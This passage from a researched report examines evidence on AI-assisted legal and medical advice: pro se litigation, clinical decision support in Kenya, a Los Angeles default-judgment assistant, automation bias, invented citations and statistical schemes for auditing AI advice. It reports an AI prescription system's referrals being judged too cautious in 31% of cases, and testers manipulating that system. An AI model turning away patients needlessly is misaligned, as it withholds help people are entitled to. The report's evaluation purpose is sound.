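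The nearest evidence comes from people who sue without a lawyer in the American federal courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that they brought 11.3% of non-prisoner civil cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. He also looked at complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, in civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under federal statutes. He could not see who had used AI, so he flagged complaints whose sentence lengths, vocabulary and variety of words resembled a model's writing. The table compares the flagged complaints with the others that people without lawyers wrote after November 2022, excluding those on standard court forms.

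| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The AI-like complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did worse. The difference in wins is based on too few cases to support a conclusion, since 6.4% is only three cases out of 47. The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case. People with weak claims may rely on AI more, and the flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the data before (79.4% against 70.2%). Many recent cases were also still open. The flag is only a guess based on style, and some complaints written before ChatGPT would also have triggered it.

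Comparing self-represented people with each other also leaves out those who would never have sued without AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted cases without lawyers that ended within six months. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 in 2025, and dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. The mix of results barely changed, and outright wins stayed below 1%. If AI brought these people to court, several hundred more each quarter got a settlement, but well over a thousand more spent time, and in many cases a $405 filing fee, on a case that a judge dismissed.

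It is uncertain how much of the rise AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* attributes the rise to growing household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. Debt is a poor explanation because people who fall behind on their debts usually become defendants, and Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167. The agencies' retreat is a more plausible explanation, at least for the large jump in 2025.

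Georgetown Law also objects that Shah and Levy used AI-detection software that nobody had validated on legal documents, but the two had partly validated it themselves. The software flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 but 18% of complaints from early 2026, and false alarms can't explain a rise that large. Because the sample includes complaints by lawyers, it shows that AI use in court documents is growing but doesn't show whether AI brought new people to court.

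### Clinical officers in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda first tried fixed rules that reminded officers how to treat common conditions, but according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the rules could not handle the variety of patients. Their replacement, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The officer can follow the advice, change it or ignore it.

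The 2025 study covered about 40,000 visits. Its results suggested that officers with the tool kept fuller notes and followed clinical standards more closely, and so made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, though this does not necessarily make patients healthier.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI decision support tool at 16 Penda clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with the same problem, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

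Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. These raw figures don't account for the uneven spread of the two groups across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the AI and 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the AI led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it may have missed a smaller benefit.

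The officers' recorded work did improve. Six family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the work appropriate were higher with AI, by a factor of 1.71 for treatment plans and 1.74 for diagnoses. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so these ratings may partly reflect the AI's writing rather than the care patients received. AI made no clear difference to how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly. Patient outcomes at Penda also had little room to improve, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI.

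In 1,000 red alerts, the doctors rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors thought the officer's decision to follow or reject the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those decisions involved advice that the doctors considered safe, because only 82 of the 1,000 cases lacked a "safe" rating.

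The officers' usual mistake was therefore probably to reject good advice or follow only part of it. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Most of these overrides by professionals seem to have been mistaken, although the panel may have been strict, and officers may have had good reasons that they did not record, such as a drug being out of stock.

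### Debt judgments in Los Angeles

No trial of this kind has followed legal clients, but there is a careful study of AI-assisted review in law. When a company sues somebody over a debt and gets no response, it can ask the court for a default judgment, which lets it win without opposition. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. In the rest, the court has to find any mistakes itself. Its staff receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although files in the study averaged 55 pages.

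In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments granted to debt buyers, companies that buy and collect unpaid debts. Three law students independently checked each case against California's requirements, and the audit used the majority view.

In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, such as the company suing too late or not proving that it owned the debt. In 10%, the company had asked for more than its original claim allowed, so the court should have reduced the sum. In 32%, the company should have had to correct its paperwork before getting a judgment.

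The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be between about 2% and 8%. If the rate were 4% across 30,000 requests a year, the court would wrongly order about 1,200 people a year to pay. In one sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on these grounds, although six had a major defect.

The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the software finds the relevant pages and prompts the model to copy out the passages that bear on it. The software then checks that each passage appears in the file and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model recommends whether the requirement is met, with links to the highlighted evidence. A reviewer can therefore check a claim about the date of the last payment by reading one line instead of 55 pages.

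To test it, they gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student spent up to ten minutes on each of 12 cases. The assistant reduced the time per requirement by 25.9% and raised accuracy from about 88% to 94%, an increase of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms. This cut the error rate by nearly half.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
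|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

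The assistant helped students most when they had to search many pages for a fact. On its own, it did better than unaided students on every requirement. Students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on all but one requirement. On average, their review raised accuracy by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The assistant helped less with serious errors. Students who used it rejected nine of the 11 cases with a defect that should have barred judgment, while students without it rejected eight. The gain was much larger for excessive sums, where students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 and those without it caught 11. Most of the remaining improvement came from students wrongly flagging valid paperwork less often.

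Worledge and colleagues also looked for over-reliance, meaning cases where a student using the assistant accepted its wrong answer and a student without it answered correctly. They found a few such cases across the requirements, although students caught most of the AI's mistakes. More often, the assistant's correct recommendations helped students reach answers they would otherwise have missed. Earlier research had found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they can check makes them less likely to. The trial's results fit that pattern but can't confirm it, because no group used the assistant without citations.

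The study tested law students rather than court staff, and gave them more than twice the usual time and a checklist that the court's standard procedure lacks. The extra time and the checklist probably helped the unaided students, so in a real court the assistant might catch more defects that would otherwise be missed. But staff who use it every day for months may stop opening the citations. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, which should give better evidence on this.

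They also summarise two earlier trials with law students. In one, GPT-4 made drafting much faster but barely changed its quality. In the other, AI highlighting cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Readers save time with a summary only if they trust it enough not to read the original.

### Does human review make AI safe?

Law firms and AI companies often respond to worries about errors by promising that a professional will check the output. The evidence for this safeguard is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and to beat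 both when the person was better. Most of the systems were older than today's language models, so the results are best read as historical evidence.

In two later medical studies cited by Bean and colleagues, AI alone also did better than the doctors who were using it. Radiologists in one study read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. The Los Angeles students, however, did at least as well as their assistant on most requirements, perhaps because they could check its evidence quickly.

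Those averages don't show what happens when the AI is wrong, so some researchers have deliberately given doctors bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists often followed it. Qazi and colleagues ran a similar trial with a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Doctors who saw recommendations with planted errors diagnosed less accurately than those who saw sound ones, although all of them had taken a course on using AI.

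A model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its answer is right. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, put 60 questions on Indian contract law to three chatbots and asked each to rate its confidence out of ten. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of nine or more on 31.7% of the questions, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. All three did poorly on questions about a 2018 change in the law and related developments, getting between 50% and 70% right. The researchers prompted them to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated their confidence ratings. Still, a solicitor who checked only the answers with low ratings could miss mistakes about recent legislation, such as one about the new deadline in our tenant's case.

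The same researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of five, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The students were volunteers describing their own habits, and careful checkers will find more invented citations. But it is plausible that people start checking properly only after a model has misled them.

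### Invented citations in court

Lawyers keep missing cases invented by AI, although they are among the easiest AI mistakes to catch because a reviewer only has to look them up. In October 2026, Damien Charlotin's worldwide database listed 2,149 cases involving AI hallucinations, and Matthew Lee's UK list had 81 confirmed or suspected ones, according to Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026).

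We cannot calculate from these totals how often review fails. They include cases where people without lawyers had no professional to check their work, and they leave out false citations that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents reached the courts without a problem, either. But when a law firm cites an invented case in a filing, either nobody checked the citation or the check failed.

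An English small claim shows how several layers of review can fail in one case. A paralegal used AI for legal research. A consultant solicitor signed a statement vouching for documents she had not checked, and a director of the firm then filed a written argument that she claimed not to have reviewed, although her name was at the end. The cases it cited were real, but the citations were wrong and the cases did not support the firm's points. The lawyer on the other side found the errors, and in April 2026 the judge referred two solicitors to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

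Three people handled the work, so the firm could have said it had human oversight, but each may have assumed somebody else had done the checking. The cases existed, so a search for their names would not have been enough, and somebody had to read them.

### When review helps and when it adds errors

Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the AI is wrong and on two things about the reviewer. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then

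*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a solicitor corrects half of a model's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, her review cuts the error rate to 14%. If a better model is wrong 2% of the time, the same review raises the error rate to 5.9%. Her review reduces errors only when the model is wrong more than about 9% of the time. A reviewer who made an older model's advice safer can therefore make its successor's advice worse, even if she is as skilled as before.

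This counts every error equally, which is often the wrong way to judge legal or medical work. If the errors she corrects would have made clients lose their homes, and the ones she adds are minor drafting faults, her review may be worth keeping even with the better model. Limiting what she can change may also make sense, because a reviewer who reconsiders the whole opinion from memory in four minutes may make many correct answers wrong, while one who only checks whether each cited case exists and supports the argument will rarely do so.

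Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the model lacked. If a chatbot made a mistake about our tenant's notice because it relied on a council page, a solicitor who rang the court could correct it. A solicitor who relied on the same page would approve the mistake, perhaps with more confidence because the chatbot had reached the same answer.

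## How could the quality of AI advice be checked year after year?

A test result applies only to one version of a model, the law on the day of the test and the cases the testers chose. All of these change, so a service that relies on AI has to keep checking samples of its real cases. It needs to check hundreds of cases to learn much about rare mistakes. Statisticians long ago developed methods for this kind of checking in factories and hospitals, but nobody seems to have published results from a full scheme for AI advice. Garfield AI in England and a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah come closest. Both started with professionals checking everything and planned to check less later.

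### Why a test result expires

Developers replace their models every few months. A new model is usually better on average, but it can be worse at a particular task, as GPT-5.1 was at marking German law exams. The law changes too, as it did for section 21 notices in May 2026.

Changes in who uses a service can also affect its error rate. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 1% of simple cases and 6% of complicated ones. If 10% of its cases are complicated, its overall error rate is 1.5%. If that share rises to 40%, the overall rate doubles to 3%, even though neither the model nor the law has changed.

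### Deciding what to count and which files to read

Suppose a housing charity uses an AI model to advise 20,000 tenants a year. Before anyone reviews a file, the charity needs to decide which mistakes are serious enough to count. The general definition of a serious error leaves room for disagreement, so reviewers also need worked examples. Telling our tenant that her notice has lapsed when it hasn't is a serious error, because she might then fail to file a defence. Failing to ask when the landlord's papers reached the court should also count, since the advice depends on that date. Misspelling the landlord's name in a letter usually shouldn't. The charity should record excessive caution separately, because a model that sends every tenant to a solicitor makes few serious errors but helps hardly anyone.

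The charity then draws files at random from everyone who used the service, including people who gave up halfway. If 1,000 of the 20,000 tenants have especially risky cases, such as a hearing within a week, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of them. The charity should therefore read another 150 risky files, but calculate the results for the two samples separately. If the model makes serious errors in 1% of ordinary cases and 8% of risky ones, its overall rate is 1.35%. Pooling all 450 files would give an expected rate of about 3.6%, which would make the service look far worse than it is.

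Reviewers also need files from human advisers to compare with the AI's. The charity should give both sets the same layout, remove the names and mix them together. Ideally it would also assign tenants to the AI or to a person at random, because otherwise the human advisers will probably get the harder cases. Some reviewers will still recognise a model's style. The charity can test for this by asking them to guess who wrote each file. If they are right much more than half the time, the review isn't blind.

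A file can also look sound because an important fact is missing. Many people in the British chatbot experiment left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about. Reviewers should therefore read the whole conversation, and the charity should phone some of the tenants to find out what they never mentioned. An LLM judge could help pick out the risky files.

### How many files are enough?

Suppose the reviewers find no serious errors in 300 random files. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.99^300), so the charity can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With 20,000 clients, that could still mean almost 200 serious errors a year. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the charity would need about 3,000 files with no serious errors. The 12 files in a legal aid review would only rule out rates above 22%, even if none had a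 serious error.

Comparing the AI with lawyers can take far more files. The usual aim is to show non-inferiority, meaning that the AI is not worse than the lawyers by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Suppose both make serious errors in 5% of files, and the charity would tolerate an AI that was up to one percentage point worse. It accepts a 2.5% risk of passing an AI that is a full point worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the lawyers. The standard statistical values for those two risks are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of files it needs from each side is

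*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01²

or about 7,450. The legal aid scheme reads roughly 3,600 files a year, so the 14,900 files in this comparison would keep its reviewers busy for about four years. At the scheme's maximum of 14 hours for 12 files, the work would take about 17,000 hours and cost £1.7 million if reviewers charged £100 an hour.

The comparison needs far fewer files if the AI is clearly better than the lawyers rather than nearly equal to them. If the AI made serious errors in 3% of files and lawyers in 5%, about 670 files from each side would be enough to show non-inferiority by the same standard. A margin of two percentage points would also reduce the number needed, to about 1,860 files from each side, but the charity would then have to be willing to accept up to 400 extra serious errors a year.

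### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they catch 70% of serious errors and wrongly flag 5% of files that have none. If 2% of files contain serious errors, then 20 of every 1,000 files have them and 980 do not. The reviewers flag 14 of the 20 and 49 of the 980, for a total of 63 files, or 6.3%, which is about three times the true rate.

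If the charity knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can work backwards:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 2%.

Because most of the flags are false, a small error in the assumed false-flag rate changes the corrected figure a lot. If reviewers' false-flag rate were 4%, the same 6.3% would imply a true rate of 3.5%. If it were 6%, the true rate would be only 0.5%. The charity would do better to have a panel of senior lawyers re-examine all 63 flagged files. If the panel confirms 14 serious errors, the charity can divide by the catch rate of 0.7 to estimate a total of 20. This estimate changes much less if the assumed rate is wrong, since a catch rate of 60% would raise it only to 23.

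To measure the catch rate, the charity can plant files with known errors among the real ones. The panel should also reread a random sample of the files that the reviewers passed. Even then, with 1,000 files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3% with the panel, and from zero to about 4% without it.

### When to raise the alarm

If the charity checked its results only once a year, it might give bad advice for months without noticing. But if it checked every week and stopped the service whenever the figures seemed high, it would eventually stop a good system because of bad luck. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control during the Second World War, lets the charity check after every file while limiting the risk of a false alarm.

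The charity chooses an acceptable rate of serious errors, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 2%. After checking each file, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at 2% than at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. A serious error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the ratio. A file without a serious error is slightly less likely at the higher rate (98% against 99%), so it reduces the ratio by about 1%.

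Suppose the charity accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm about a system with a 1% error rate, and a 10% risk of missing a system with a 2% error rate. It should then raise the alarm when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and accept the system when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. It should keep reading while the ratio is between these two thresholds.

Five serious errors in the first 50 files trigger the alarm, because that result is about 20 times as likely if the serious error rate is 2% as it is if the rate is 1% (2⁵ × (0.98/0.99)⁴⁵ ≈ 20). The charity can accept the system if the first 222 files contain no serious errors. Each serious error cancels out the evidence from about 68 clean files.

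| Serious errors found | Alarm if they occur within | Accept if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No alarm | 222 files |
| 2 | No alarm | 361 files |
| 5 | 61 files | 569 files |
| 8 | 269 files | 776 files |
| 10 | 408 files | 915 files |

On average, the test needs about 640 files to reach a decision if the true rate is 1%, and about 610 if it is 2%. A conventional test with the same risks of error would need nearly 1,200 every time. If the true rate were 5%, the alarm would usually go off after about 120 files.

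Four serious errors are too few to trigger the test's alarm, even if they occur in the first four files, because they raise the ratio only to 16. The charity therefore needs a separate rule for errors so bad that a single one justifies stopping. It should also count only errors that the panel has confirmed, because reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of sound files would otherwise soon trigger the alarm for a perfect system. Since the reviewers catch only 70% of serious errors, the charity should compare confirmed errors with rates of 0.7% and 1.4% instead. A clean start would then have to last about 320 files.

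Monitoring should continue after a system is accepted. The charity could start the test again, but a long good record within one run can hide a later decline. After 200 clean files, it would take eight serious errors in quick succession to raise the alarm, instead of five. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) describes a related method, the CUSUM chart, which avoids this by never letting good results build up to offset later errors.

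If an alarm went off, the charity could keep the service open and go back to having a person check every answer while it looked for the cause. Closing the service would leave many of the tenants without help.

### Bristol and Harold Shipman

Researchers have tested this method on real medical disasters. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied it retrospectively to deaths among three groups: babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995; Harold Shipman's patients aged 65 and over (Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients); and adults who had heart surgery from a team in London. The risk-adjusted version of the test allows for how likely each patient was to die anyway, so surgeons who take on very sick patients don't look bad for that reason alone.

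In Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register came out, years before the operations stopped. For Shipman, it could have raised one in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and whom the researchers compared him with. The police arrested him in 1998, so an alarm in 1985 might have saved many lives, and one in 1997 very few. The test didn't raise an alarm about everyone, as the London surgeons' results were close to what the researchers expected.

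Spiegelhalter and colleagues already knew which doctors had caused harm, so the method might work less well in routine use. A health service that monitored 1,000 good doctors with a 5% false-alarm risk would needlessly investigate about 50 of them. False alarms should be less of a burden with AI, because there are far fewer models than doctors. One model may also handle more cases in a month than a family doctor sees in a year, so evidence builds up faster. But law has no accepted way to adjust for case difficulty, which is another reason to assign cases at random.

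### New models and clients' results

Files without errors from one model are weak evidence about its replacement. Before switching, the charity should test the new version on a private collection of past cases, with the answers updated for changes in the law. The collection should include every case in which an earlier model made a serious error. If the new version does well, the charity can give it a small share of real cases, have people check all of its answers, and restart the sequential test from zero. The FDA takes a similar approach when it approves updates to medical devices in advance.

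Frequent updates require a lot of checking. If the charity changed models every two months and had to read 640 files to assess each one, it would read more than 3,800 files a year, slightly more than the whole legal aid scheme. Keeping one version for a year would require much less checking, as long as its developer kept it available. The charity would still have to test it again when housing law changed, or when someone rewrote the model's instructions or gave it a new search tool.

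Finally, the charity needs to know what happened to its clients. It could link its files to court records to see who lost their home, and contact a random sample of tenants six months later. These results come too late to protect those tenants and depend partly on luck, but they can reveal mistakes that reviewers share with the model, such as the council's account of the section 21 deadline. The charity might discover such a mistake only when tenants it had reassured started to appear in the court's possession orders.

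### Garfield AI

The SRA authorised Garfield AI, a debt-recovery firm, in 2025. Its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, planned to check every output at first and move to sampling later. The firm had five employees at the time, according to the Law Gazette, so it could not have kept checking every output if the business grew quickly.

The results Garfield has announced are mostly about how much work it has done. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that the firm has processed more than 600 claims, worth between £30 and £10,000 each, and recovered around £500,000. In May 2026 it also won its first trial, for a freelancer whose client owed her £7,000. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reports that Garfield prepared the case for about £400 and then instructed a barrister for the three-hour hearing, where the court also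 dismissed a counterclaim. The barrister thought the AI-drafted documents were good enough for the trial.

The case shows that the service can take a disputed claim to judgment, but it is only one result, and a human advocate presented the claim. Garfield does not appear to have published how many of its claims failed, how many serious errors it found, or how often Young had to correct the software. The correction rate would be the most useful figure, because it would show whether it was safe to start sampling. It is also unclear whether the firm has started sampling.

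At this scale, sampling would lose a lot of information. If Garfield reviewed a random tenth of its 600 claims and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. If it reviewed all 600 and found none, the limit would be about 0.5%. The evidence would apply only to the kind of case the firm had handled. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Garfield was considering small claims about housing disrepair, and tenants could learn little from a good record on unpaid invoices about how well it would handle those.

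### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has published much more. Since the start of 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests for patients with long-term conditions. It checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other drugs, and either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't prescribe new drugs, change doses or renew controlled substances.

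Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of checking. The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation to the agreement, treating each patient as one case.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | If they find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
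| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of patients |

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* both say that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. But the contract sets a single total of 250 patients, though Doctronic may have chosen to do more. The contract sorts its 192 drugs into nine broad classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would mean 2,250 reviews. A single batch of 250, spread evenly, would give about 28 patients per class. If doctors found no serious errors among 28 patients on blood thinners, for example, they still could not rule out a 10% rate of serious errors with those drugs.

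The second phase has a similar discrepancy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says doctors will check only a 10% sample in that phase. The contract allows the state to approve changes in writing, so the plan may have changed.

In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal. The contract, signed in October 2025, was due to expire after one year unless the state extended it.

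In May, Utah released results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought the referral was right in 69% of them and too cautious in 31%.

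When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. This method favors the AI, because the second doctor saw only renewals the first had not approved and so could only raise the approval rate. A second doctor who also reviewed some of the approved renewals would probably have objected to a few. The charity's panel would face the same problem if it looked only at flagged files.

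The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about something important. Utah has considered requiring Doctronic to get access to patients' existing health records. State slides list improved requirements on records among the changes to the pilot, along with the removal of one drug from the approved list.

These doctors worked for Doctronic, knew they were checking an AI, and reviewed no comparable renewals by human doctors. The figures therefore don't show whether the system is safer than a busy family doctor, who may renew a prescription without speaking to the patient. Utah has since begun an independent review of the data.

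The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, gave an update after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found ways to manipulate the system, although the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was not yet robust evidence that patients benefited. The absence of reported serious incidents is reassuring, but doctors were approving every prescription, so it is better evidence about the doctors and the AI together than about the AI alone. Doctronic also has to report only the harm it knows about, and a patient who suffers a side effect may never connect it with the renewal.

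The pilot's biggest gap is its handling of updates. The three phases count patients, and the count doesn't restart when Doctronic changes the system. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found some referrals too cautious. That may well help patients, but the changed system may also approve more unsafe renewals, and the earlier reviews would not have tested it. Michelle Mello of Stanford has similarly warned, according to TechTarget, that vendors may change a tool significantly after its approval with much less scrutiny.

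In October 2026 Utah announced three more medical pilots and a network of outside evaluators. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that one of the pilots, run by August AI, will also renew prescriptions, starting with about 148 mostly lower-risk drugs, and will be evaluated by a third party. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), doctors or other licensed prescribers will again start by checking the system's decisions before they take effect, and will later check them afterwards. These pilots may produce better evidence than Doctronic's, but they have just begun.

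### Who could run such a scheme?

Whoever checks the advice needs to see the files, have no stake in the result and be able to pay the reviewers. Each of the main candidates fails at least one of these requirements.

| | Access to files | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Complete and immediate | Weak, because bad results hurt its business | Lowest |
| Insurer | Claims, plus any files its policy entitles it to inspect | Moderate | Fairly low, and added to premiums |
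| Regulator | Good, if the law lets it demand random files | Fairly strong | Moderate, usually paid by the profession |
| Court | Documents that reach the court, and the result | Strong | Staff time that courts are short of |
| Public institute | None without consent or a new law | Strong, if its funding is secure | Highest, because it must build everything |

A firm should check its own work, since only the firm can catch a mistake the same day. But it also chooses which results to publish. An insurer has a financial reason to find errors that lead to claims, and it could require regular checks on a sample of the AI's advice as a condition of cover. Doctronic already has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But an insurer has less reason to look for errors that clients never discover, and such errors are common in legal work.

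Courts see both sides' documents and know who won. A court could check every default judgment for excessive sums, as the Los Angeles study did for a sample. But it never sees advice that persuaded someone not to bring or defend a claim. A judge might also be uncomfortable auditing the system advising one of the parties.

Regulators can make participation compulsory, so bad performers can't withdraw as they did from the Vals tests. But regulators may have interests of their own. The Utah office that oversees Doctronic also approved the pilot, so a failure would embarrass the office. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's suspension. It might have been stricter, but its members belong to the profession whose work the AI would take over.

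The work would probably be best split between the regulator, which could compel firms to supply files, and a public institute, which would draw the sample, choose the reviewers and publish the results. A levy on the companies that sell the advice could pay for it. If reviewers worked at the legal aid scheme's pace and cost £100 an hour, a sequential test of 640 files would cost about £75,000, excluding the panel's time. That is too much for a small charity but modest for a developer with millions of people using its model for advice.

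Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for law than for medicine. A client's conversations with a solicitor are generally protected by legal privilege, which belongs to the client, so the solicitor cannot give the file to a researcher without the client's permission. The charity could ask for permission, but clients who agree may differ from those who refuse. If 70% agree and their files have a serious error rate of 1%, while the rest have a rate of 4%, the reviewers will find a rate of 1% when the true rate across all clients' files is 1.9%.

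Removing names and addresses helps, and the Utah contract requires Doctronic to send the state random excerpts with personal details removed. But redaction can remove facts a reviewer needs. Without the date the landlord's papers reached the court, nobody could tell whether our tenant got the right advice. It would be safer to let reviewers read complete files on a secure system, under the same duty of confidentiality as the solicitor, and release only the totals. Legislation could authorise this for a random sample of cases and state that the other side in a dispute gains no right to see the files.

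General chatbots are even harder to check. When someone asks ChatGPT about an eviction notice, only the user and the developer have a record of the conversation, and the user may not want a stranger to read it. Outside evaluators could ask users to donate their conversations, or recruit real tenants to use the chatbot and share the results, as IFF Research did with people who needed a will. Neither method gives a random sample, so the developer would still know more about the chatbot's mistakes than anyone else.

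## Who answers when AI-assisted advice is wrong?

A client who gets bad advice from an English solicitor, or from an authorised law firm that runs on AI, can claim against a business that must carry insurance. Someone who gets the same advice from a general chatbot has no ombudsman to complain to, and the developer may owe them nothing. Much of the law is unsettled because few cases about AI advice have reached judgment.

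Suppose our tenant hears that her section 21 notice has lapsed, so she ignores the court papers and the landlord gets a possession order without a hearing. The notice had not lapsed, because he had lodged his papers in time, but his failure to protect her deposit would have given her a good defence. Moving and paying a higher rent cost her £5,000. What she can recover depends on where the wrong answer came from.

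| | A solicitor who relied on a chatbot | An authorised AI law firm | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she can sue | The solicitor's firm | The firm | The developer, on uncertain grounds |
| Whom a professional regulator can discipline | The solicitor, her supervisor and the firm | The firm and its solicitors | Nobody |
| Who insures | The firm's compulsory insurer | The firm's compulsory insurer | Any insurer the developer has chosen to use |
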